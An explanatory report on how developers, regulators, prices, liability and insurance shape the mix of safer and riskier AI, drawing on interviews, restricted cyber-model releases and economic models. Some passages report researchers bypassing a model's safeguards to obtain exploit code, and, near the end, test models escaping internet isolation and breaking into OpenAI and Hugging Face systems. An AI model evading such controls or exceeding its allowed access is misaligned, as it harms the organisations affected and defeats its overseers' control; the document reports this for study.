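People who build agents know something about the safety tax from experience. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. Their agents did jobs such as customer support and managing computer systems. Each developer ranked several risks, then explained what might cause one of them and what the team had done to prevent it.

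Many of the developers had made their products safer by making them less like agents.

| What developers limited | Developers who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 7 of 35 | Asking the user before deleting something |
| Tools and surroundings | 8 of 35 | Giving each tool one narrow purpose |
| Difficulty of the goals | 5 of 35 | Assigning easier problems |
| Freedom to adapt | 15 of 35 | Fixing the order of steps in advance |

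One developer's team had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, because the agent could handle a wider range of requests. It was also less consistent. By the time of the interview, the team had turned it into what the developer called a "predefined workflow", something between the simple search and the flexible agent.

Twelve of the 35 developers said reducing risk could make an agent perform worse. One said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Twenty-two said reducing risk added to engineering costs, since teams have to build the controls and then maintain them as new threats appear. Some also worried about delays and about paying for the extra computing that safety checks require.

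Some limits probably made the products better, though. Errors accumulate when an agent works through many steps. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a five-step task succeeds 77% of the time and a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. Giving the agent shorter tasks may therefore make a product both safer and more useful. One developer had users check the agent's work partway through long tasks, so that they didn't have to wait an hour to discover that it had misunderstood.

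Letting AI act independently also had benefits. One team let its agent check whether a computer fault had cleared and, if not, try another repair. The agent fixed more problems, even though its first diagnosis was no better than before. A tool that suggested one repair and stopped would not have had that advantage unless an employee kept going back to it for another suggestion.

Lee and colleagues recorded what developers said but didn't measure how much safety or performance changed. The developers all worked at one company and already had experience reducing risks, so other developers may do less to reduce them. The counts include only developers who brought up a subject, so more of them could have limited their agents than the counts show.

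The developers also paid most attention to risks that threatened the product's success, and less to wider problems such as lost jobs. This suggests companies will readily choose the safer design when it also prevents costly errors for themselves or their customers, but have much less reason to when the harm falls on other people.

### Which kinds of work could switch?

Safer kinds of AI look most able to replace riskier ones where a person would have to read the result anyway. A doctor who considers an AI's diagnosis before treating a patient loses little if the AI can't prescribe the drug itself. The same is true of a lawyer who has to sign a contract or an employee who decides whether to give a large refund.

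For routine work, the best substitute for a riskier AI may be a simpler machine. *Satisf-AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests redesigning jobs so that narrow programs can do them, and gives the example of a restaurant that did this with robots. Similarly, a company that receives thousands of questions about delivery dates could answer most of them with a program that looks up the order and fills in a standard reply. The company wouldn't need a general agent for this, or an employee to approve each message.

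*Satisf-AI* expresses optimism that simple algorithms could choose and run experiments while scientists direct them, but Matteucci and colleagues list autonomous scientific discovery among the areas that would lose most from limits on agency. Amdahl's law suggests that both could be right, but about different fields. If a drug trial takes three years, a week of human review adds less than 1% to the time. If a software experiment takes ten minutes, an hour of review makes each round seven times as long.

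Supervised tools look least able to replace agents in work where an opponent or a market sets the pace, such as combat or high-speed trading. Long-term planning is also difficult for them, because the value of each decision depends on many later ones. *Satisf-AI* describes decision-making as the hardest area to make safe, and suggests using markets in which people bet on the results of large decisions. These might help a company decide whether to build a factory, but would be too slow for managing its stock from hour to hour.

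Programming is somewhere in between. Approving every command is tedious, but Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, so they seem willing to review larger decisions. The realistic substitute for an unrestricted coding agent is probably another agent with narrower access and a few well-chosen checks, not a chatbot that only suggests code.

Researchers could measure the safety tax directly by giving the same model to three randomly chosen groups of employees. One group would have a version that only drafts, another an agent with limited permissions, and the third an agent free to act alone. The researchers would then compare the time taken, the quality of the work, and the harm to customers and other outsiders. They would need to repeat the study as models improved, because a small tax could become large within a year.

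The harm would be the hardest part to measure. If an agent reveals a client's secret in one of every 10,000 emails, a company that sends 1,000 emails a week would wait ten weeks, on average, for a leak. A month-long trial would probably measure the time the agent saved but end before the first leak.

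## Which decisions and policies can change the mix of AI in use?

Developers and regulators can change the mix of AI in use within days, because they control which systems people can get. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their strongest hacking capabilities from the general public, and in 2023 California took one company's driverless taxis off its roads. Government purchasing, taxes, liability and insurance might also move people toward safer AI, but the evidence comes mostly from stated intentions, economic models and a simulation.

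### Two versions of the same model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Such a model can help companies repair their software but can also help criminals break into it, so Anthropic gave it only to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

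Others spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In early June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including companies that provide power, water and healthcare.

A week later, Anthropic released the model's successor in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners and Claude Fable 5 for general sale. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable's extra safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. They also block many harmless requests, because Anthropic set them to allow only what looks clearly safe. Fable is therefore safer because Anthropic limits how it can be used, and Anthropic can relax those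 limits for customers it trusts.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the strongest cyber capabilities | What other customers could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | Older models |
| June 2 | About 200 organisations | Older models |
| June 9 | A small group of trusted partners | Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked |
| August 21 | Trusted partners | Fable 5, and for some companies a scanner that runs on Mythos 5 |
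| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access | Models with the standard safeguards |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that searches a company's own code for flaws and suggests repairs, which a person must approve. Customers never give instructions to Mythos directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. This compromise comes close to the specialised services that Eric Drexler proposed, although the scanner runs on a general model.

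OpenAI also sells different versions to different customers. Its Daybreak programme gives approved security teams either its GPT-5.6 Sol model with some safeguards removed, or GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained to refuse less. When OpenAI tested the versions on advanced requests, such as help getting past a login, the ordinary version responded to 1.5%, the version with fewer safeguards to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them.

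In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capabilities. The public version reviews code and repairs flaws but won't write a program to show that a flaw can be exploited, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI limited the most advanced features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

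### What restricted release has changed

Restricted release changed who could use these capabilities. In OpenAI's tests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of the advanced requests. Neither fact shows how much hacking people do with AI in total, because someone Anthropic turns away may find another company's model that will help.

The restriction was meant to give defenders time before other companies had similar models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many would have them within 6 to 12 months. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws now takes longer than finding them. For example, a company that found 500 flaws and repaired 20 a week would need 25 weeks, or nearly all of a six-month head start.

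For most customers, the safety tax seems to be small. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public version of a later model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% and the restricted version scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These are also Anthropic's own figures, and test scores don't measure the annoyance of harmless requests being refused. Security researchers lose much more, because the classifiers block the work they want to do.

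### Government buyers

A government can favour safer AI without banning anything, by buying only products that meet its conditions. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies how to use and buy AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about who receives benefits, agencies must test a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and have people oversee it. They must stop using systems that don't comply. A companion memo on purchasing focused more on competition, data and avoiding dependence on one supplier. In December 2025 the budget office added requirements meant to make chatbots and other language models truthful and politically neutral.

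None of these rules requires agencies to choose a less autonomous product. The oversight requirement comes closest, but an agency could meet it with either a tool that drafts decisions or an AI agent that asks for approval.

The Pentagon used its buying power to push for fewer restrictions in the dispute with Anthropic that led to the ChatGPT boycott. This is the clearest recent case of suppliers responding to a government buyer, but only the supplier and the contract terms changed, not the design of a model.

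Governments also have less influence over AI developers than the US Navy had over reactor builders. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and two other developers each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of that year. A developer might add an approval step for such a customer but would be unlikely to redesign its main product. Researchers could test whether purchasing rules affect supply by checking whether features that developers build for agencies later appear in their products for other customers.

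### How California removed a robotaxi company

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department said that the cars weren't safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

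When a California agency suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company's driverless service in the state ended at once, whatever passengers thought of it. Less than three months earlier, another state agency had allowed Cruise to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. After the suspension, Cruise also paused its driverless cars in other states, where California had no authority. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed to that decision, but it wasn't the only cause.

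Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, kept its permits. Its paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in August 2023 to more than 250,000 a week in April 2025. We can't tell how much of this growth came from Cruise's absence, because Waymo was also expanding into new cities.

Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human driving in the same areas and found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, and the study did not compare Waymo with Cruise. But the result suggests that a carefully run driverless service can be much safer than the cars it replaces.

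That makes it harder to judge how suspending Cruise affected total safety. If its passengers switched to Waymo, they were probably safer. If they went back to taxis with human drivers, the result depends on whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than those drivers, just as the effect of closing German reactors depended on the coal plants that replaced them. The regulator also had a reason to act that crash rates don't reflect, because it can't supervise a company that misleads it about accidents.

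### When the US government stopped a model

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and says they could do the same. If so, the order removed a popular product while leaving the worrying capability on sale elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it published the names of the models it tested, so others could check.

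Use of Fable fell to zero during the suspension. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but nobody has published figures on how many did so and how many went to a rival. The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A government that controls access can therefore get a developer to change its product in weeks, whereas carmakers took years to respond to fuel prices.

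However, when orders are unpredictable, developers don't know what rules to design for. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government gave no written details of its concern, and argues that the same standard would stop nearly all new models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

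The European Union has such a process under its AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, whether customers use them as tools or as agents, so the law doesn't directly favour tools.

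Illinois's audit law can help outsiders judge how careful each developer is without taking any product off sale, but this helps only if careless developers seldom pass. Showing that the European or the Illinois law has changed the mix would require evidence of what developers release or what customers use, since a legal power shows only what lawmakers intended.

### When it is best to adopt slowly

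Regulators often have to decide how to treat a technology before they know whether it is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses an economic model to work out how quickly society should adopt such a technology.

In the model, the economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. In the main example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Sectors then have reason to return to the old technology, but half of those using the new one can't. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less. A stuck sector suffers damage worth between one and five times its output for as long as it keeps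 using the new technology.

Society learns which technologies are dangerous by waiting to see which ones cause disasters. If 200 of 1,000 new technologies will eventually cause a disaster, and about 126 of them do so within 20 years, then 74 of the 874 that still look safe are dangerous. The chance that any one technology that still looks safe is dangerous has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

A sector should adopt the new technology when:

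this year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × total future loss if stuck

At first, it is better for a sector to wait before adopting AI, because the gain is small and the chance of a disaster is relatively high. Waiting a year means losing that year's gain, but adopting too soon may cause permanent damage. As the years pass without a disaster, the gain grows and the chance of a disaster falls.

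The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to their example. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one will ever happen | Best share of sectors using the new technology, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Best share if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
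| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, society should adopt the faster-improving technology more slowly after the first couple of decades. One reason is the assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that rapid growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

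These dates aren't forecasts. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses little by waiting. If the slower-improving technology started out 20% better, the best share after 20 years would be about 30% instead of 3%. The example also assumes that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If people discover AI's dangers mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and it may be better to try it in a few sectors first. Years without a disaster are also reassuring only if somebody would have noticed the harm.

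### Why the rules should differ between sectors

Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first. In the example with 2.6% growth, a sector should be using the technology after 30 years if a disaster would cost it at most about 2.2 times its output. A sector that would lose five times its output should wait more than a decade longer.

Companies left to themselves adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation on social media. It could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so they might be among the first to adopt it when they should be among the last.

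The ideal tax would charge each sector for the expected harm it causes others. Suppose a disaster would cost a sector four times its output, and companies in that sector would bear half the damage. With 2.6% growth, the tax should be about 30% of the sector's output after 20 years without a disaster, and about 12% after 40 years. A government would need to know a great deal to set such a tax for every sector.

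A single tax on all sectors is simpler, but the companies with the least to lose will still adopt first, even if their sector could do the most harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox," in which the government bans the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the other sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt it. They prove that, under their assumptions, some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation, and say that combining it with a tax generally works better than using either alone.

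The same reasoning could apply to agents and supervised tools, with supervised tools as the old technology. A government might let travel companies use unsupervised agents now but make hospitals and power companies wait. An enforced ban on agents in hospitals would change which AI they use. We can't tell from the model whether the ban would lower total harm, because that depends on dangers nobody has measured yet. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out ways of making the technology safer to use, and note that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse.

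### Prices and liability

Developers already influence the mix through their prices, and not always toward supervised tools. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the basic price the same but cut the charge for information the model had already processed by 75%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) points out that this should make long-running agents cheaper. If an agent's task costs $10, of which $6 is for going back over earlier material, the cut lowers the cost to $5.50. Someone who asks a chatbot one short question saves almost nothing. The cut's effect on how much people use agents is still only a reasonable guess.

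A tax on agents could instead move users toward assistants. A small tax would be enough to make users like the bookkeeper switch, since she gained only slightly more from her agent than from her assistant.

Liability can have the same effect without the government setting a price. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him false information about discounted fares. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, and lost. If companies expect to pay for such errors, they have more reason to have an employee check the answers. But Air Canada owed only about 800 Canadian dollars, much less than the cost of an employee, and most customers with a small loss never make a claim. The case shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot says, but it doesn't show that liability has changed which systems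 companies use.

### What insurance might do

Insurance can make companies more willing to use AI, because it protects them from losses they couldn't afford. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this by simulating 300 firms, with a language model making each firm's decisions. Firms could buy AI services from four vendors, which differed in price, productivity and risk. To generate plausible accidents, the researchers had an AI agent do office tasks, such as drafting emails and tidying up files, in a closed test environment, and converted its mistakes into financial losses.

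They ran the simulation three times with insurance on sale and three times without it.

| Average after 300 simulated days | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Insurable losses left with the firms | $4.6 million | $3.1 million |

Adoption was 6 to 13 percentage points higher with insurance in all three pairs of runs. But no real company bought insurance or decided to use AI, and a language model may not react to danger as a manager would. The result is best treated as a hypothesis to test with real firms.

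Even if real firms behaved the same way, they might not cause less harm, because insurance pays for a loss after it has happened. In the simulation, insurers paid $4.7 million in claims and firms still bore $3.1 million, for a total of $7.8 million, compared with $4.6 million in the market without insurance. If the two totals count the same kinds of loss, losses rose by about two-thirds, probably because more firms used AI and started using it sooner. Yuan and colleagues also held moral hazard constant, leaving out the possibility that insured firms become more careless.

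The simulation doesn't show whether insurance moves firms toward safer AI either. Yuan and colleagues compare the four vendors' risks and market shares only in the market with insurance, so we can't tell whether the riskier vendors would have sold more without it. The simulated firms did respond to the price of insurance, though, accepting 51% of the quotes at or below the median and only 3% of the more expensive ones.

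Real insurers could use that price sensitivity by charging less to cover a tool that drafts emails than to cover an agent that sends them. They would need records of how often each kind of system causes a claim, which take time to collect and can go out of date when a developer releases a new model. Companies would also need to be liable for the harm they do to others. Otherwise the premium would reflect only their own losses, and the cheapest system to insure might still be dangerous to other people.

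## Would a safer mix lower the overall risk from AI?

A safer mix would lower the overall risk if nothing else changed. But people may use AI more once it is safer, and better safeguards may encourage developers to build more dangerous systems. Based on models of competition, these reactions could cancel some or all of the benefit, though nobody has measured them among real AI developers.

### How growth can cancel the benefit

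Suppose people use AI for 100 tasks a year. They use a riskier kind for 60 tasks, with 1 unit of expected harm per task, and a safer kind for the other 40, with 0.1 units per task. The table shows what happens if 30 tasks move to the safer kind and total use then doubles.

| | Riskier uses | Safer uses | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 40 | 64 |
| After 30 tasks move | 30 | 70 | 37 |
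| After total use doubles | 60 | 140 | 74 |

Moving to the safer mix lowers the harm by 42%, but a 73% growth in use returns it to 64 units. Whether that growth counts against the safer mix depends on what caused the growth. If use would have doubled anyway, the old mix would have led to 128 units of harm, so the move prevented 54 of them.

The harm also depends on which kind of use grows. If only the safer kind grew, people would have to use it for 340 tasks instead of 70 before the harm returned to 64. A safer email agent that attracts cautious law firms would therefore add little harm, unless the firms later gave it more freedom.

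Adding up harm like this makes sense for misdirected payments and leaked files, but less so for a catastrophe that a single system could cause. Moving a million office workers from agents to drafting tools might not change the chance that one experimental system escapes its developer's control.

### When safeguards encourage risk

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each use safer. For example, a company might let an agent send 10,000 emails a month because it can tolerate one leak a month. If a new filter stops nine leaks in ten, the company could let the agent send 100,000 emails a month and still have one leak a month. But if it has only 20,000 emails a month to send, leaks fall to one every five months.

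*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay describes the evidence as especially strong in NASCAR, an American motor-racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race.

The essay also explains how risk compensation can occur with a single AI developer and no rivals. Suppose a developer values life without AI at 10, values each unit of AI capability at 1, and values a catastrophe at zero. It chooses the capability that gives the highest expected value:

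expected value = (10 + capability) × chance of avoiding catastrophe

Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−capability ÷ safety work), so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. The developer then does best with a capability equal to the amount of safety work minus 10. In the last two columns, the developer gains nothing from capability above 30.

| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 30 | Chance of catastrophe |
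|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 39% | 10 | 39% |
| 40 | 30 | 53% | 30 | 53% |
| 80 | 70 | 58% | 30 | 31% |
| 300 | 290 | 62% | 30 | 10% |

With 10 units of safety work, AI is so dangerous that the developer builds none. More safety work makes it worth building, which creates danger where there was none. Without a limit, each further safety improvement leads the developer to build something so much more capable that catastrophe becomes more likely. If there is a limit, the developer eventually has no reason to build anything more capable, so more safety work reduces the danger.

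Aeroplanes probably followed the second pattern. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines gain little by flying recklessly.

The percentages in the table are extreme because the developer values the hundredth unit of capability as much as the first. The essay doesn't estimate the size of this effect for AI, but it suggests asking how much more a developer could gain if safety were no concern. For AI, that may be a great deal.

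### Why shared safety advances may not help

Competition can make risk compensation worse. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to keep agents within their instructions, and every developer learns about it. A developer could keep its agent as powerful as before and accept the lower risk, or make the agent more powerful until the risk was as high as before. If a rival makes its agent more powerful, the first developer may have to do the same or lose customers. In the model, this competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

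A safety advance still reduces risk if companies are already at a "performance boundary", where making their systems more powerful would cost too much. A careless company is probably at this boundary, so the advance makes its products safer. A careful company has been holding back, so it can respond by taking more risk. Small advances may therefore not lower the total risk, but an advance large enough to bring companies to the boundary does.

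A safety advance can even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions this requires unlikely to hold. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps developers build more powerful systems, which would push the boundary outward.

Real developers are holding back in some areas, such as hacking, where Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their best capabilities. Better safeguards might lead them to release more. Similarly, Anthropic's change from manual approval to automated review in Claude Code added a safeguard that let an agent work with less human attention. Many users had already stopped reading the agent's requests, so the change didn't necessarily make it more dangerous.

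### When helping a careful developer backfires

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that making computing power cheaper for one AI developer can reduce safety. Buyers who want safer AI might give a similar kind of help by spending their money with the most careful developer. In the paper's model, developers buy computing power and divide it between making their AI perform better and making it safer. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, but a disaster harms all of them. The researchers used a computer to find the plans that no developer would want to abandon, then repeated the calculation with cheaper computing power for one developer.

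Suppose the careful developer would lose more from a disaster than its rival. If a government halves the careful developer's computing costs, the rival falls behind and may spend less on safety to catch up. The careful developer can't always make up for this by spending more on safety itself. Subsidising the careless developer can be safer, because it is then under less pressure to cut safety spending, and the careful developer is less willing to make such cuts to keep up.

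The result is different if the careful developer is the one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. When its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better than subsidising the rival. A very large subsidy to either developer also lowers the risk, as long as the winner doesn't want to build advanced AI sooner for its own sake, because competitors can no longer keep up and the winner can spend freely on safety.

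Making computing power more expensive for everyone doesn't always reduce the risk either. If computing power improves safety and performance at the same rate, a higher price makes identical developers safer only when safety gets harder quickly enough as performance rises. Doubling an AI's performance would have to more than halve the odds of avoiding a disaster for the same spending on safety.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results for many combinations of assumptions but couldn't prove them in general. The model also leaves out that a customer who switches to a more careful developer takes revenue away from the careless one. She can also insist on an audit or an approval step, whereas the developers in the model can spend a subsidy however they like. The model is therefore a good reason for a government to attach safety conditions to its support, but weak evidence that customers do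 harm by choosing a careful developer.

### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment completed by 340 people recruited online. They played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, and tied players shared it.

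A player who won or tied could lose everything if she had chosen Unsafe. If she had chosen it in every round, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. Choosing it less often lowered the risk, so in the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45% risk.

Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, although the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regressions are consistent with each other.

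After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if her opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after rounds in which both had played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and her opponent chose Safe, she was, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again if she was ahead.

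The experiment also differs from AI development in important ways. Players risked only their own winnings, while a developer's mistakes can harm everyone else. They had no regulators or customers to worry about, and most races ended within about ten rounds. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer without one.

The players' response to an opponent's last move is the most relevant finding for steering. If developers behave the same way, one developer's caution might make its rivals more careful. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a subsidy can have the opposite effect on rivals. But the whole history of a race influenced both players' choices, so we can't tell how much one player's move caused the other's.

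### What makes developers race

Economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons developers build AI too fast. Moving early improves a developer's chance of becoming the commercial leader. Each developer also ignores part of the danger its speed creates, namely that a catastrophe would destroy its rivals too.

The model follows three developers from the point when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing developers reach the second point in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The table shows the results when Gan removes one reason for racing at a time.

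| Situation | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both reasons present | 50% | 75% |
| Arriving early brings no commercial advantage | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| A common rule for all developers | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the commercial contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule. If each developer already counts all the danger, removing the contest lowers the chance by only a further 27 points. The contest and developers' failure to count all the danger reinforce each other, so no single percentage describes how much the contest matters. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap on average.

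In this model, risk compensation offsets only part of a safety improvement. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Developers speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. They also speed up when required to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, and the chance of catastrophe is then 54%.

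One developer's restraint helps less than a common rule. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down too, but only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

Customers could in theory make arriving early matter less by waiting for a careful developer's product instead of taking the first one. In the main scenario, a developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize. If arriving early mattered half as much, that chance would be about 44%. Developers would then race more slowly, taking 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. However, Gan doesn't model customers' choices or count any revenue from serving them.

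The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their computing power on research. The pace of the race is therefore an assumption, and Gan uses the model to work out what could explain it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would produce that pace. The percentages aren't forecasts, and the model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what any developer will do.

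### Danger before release

Choosing another product can't protect customers from a dangerous system that was never on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that only the company could use was mainly responsible.

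CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. It had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Safeguards on the public versions of these models could not have prevented the incident, because it happened during internal tests. If such tests added 20 units of expected harm to the earlier example, moving 30 tasks to safer AI would lower the total from 84 to 57, a fall of 32% instead of 42%. If most of the danger came from testing, changing what customers use would hardly affect the total.

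Buyers can still ask how a developer runs its tests, but they need someone independent to check the answer. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, OpenAI limited them to events between July 7 and 13, so their report couldn't establish how the company had handled the behaviour since May.

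### When safer products pay for riskier research

A developer can spend the revenue from a safe product on a dangerous one. Someone who pays for ChatGPT's help with recipes can't stop OpenAI from spending her money on autonomous agents. Sometimes the two products share a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, so customers of the restricted version help pay for the unrestricted one.

A dollar spent on a safer product may add less than a dollar to dangerous research, because investors might have paid for the research anyway, or the developer might spend the money on serving more customers. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare the research budgets of similar developers after one of them gained customers for reasons unrelated to its research. Customers have less reason to worry about funding dangerous research if they buy from a company that sells only a narrow tool,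 such as software for reading X-rays.

Safety research can also make riskier products possible. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. This method makes AI more reliable, so developers may feel comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

### What rivals and open-weight models can supply

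If one developer withholds a product, some of its customers may find a substitute. Suppose that 10 of the 30 tasks that moved to safer AI go to a rival instead. If the rival's product is as risky as the original, the total harm is 46 instead of 37. If it is 2.8 times as risky, the total is 64, the same as before the shift.

Open-weight models make it harder to withhold a capability, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. A developer can't take such a model back after release, and users can remove many of its safeguards. Restricting a capability in other products therefore mainly delays access until an open-weight model can match it.

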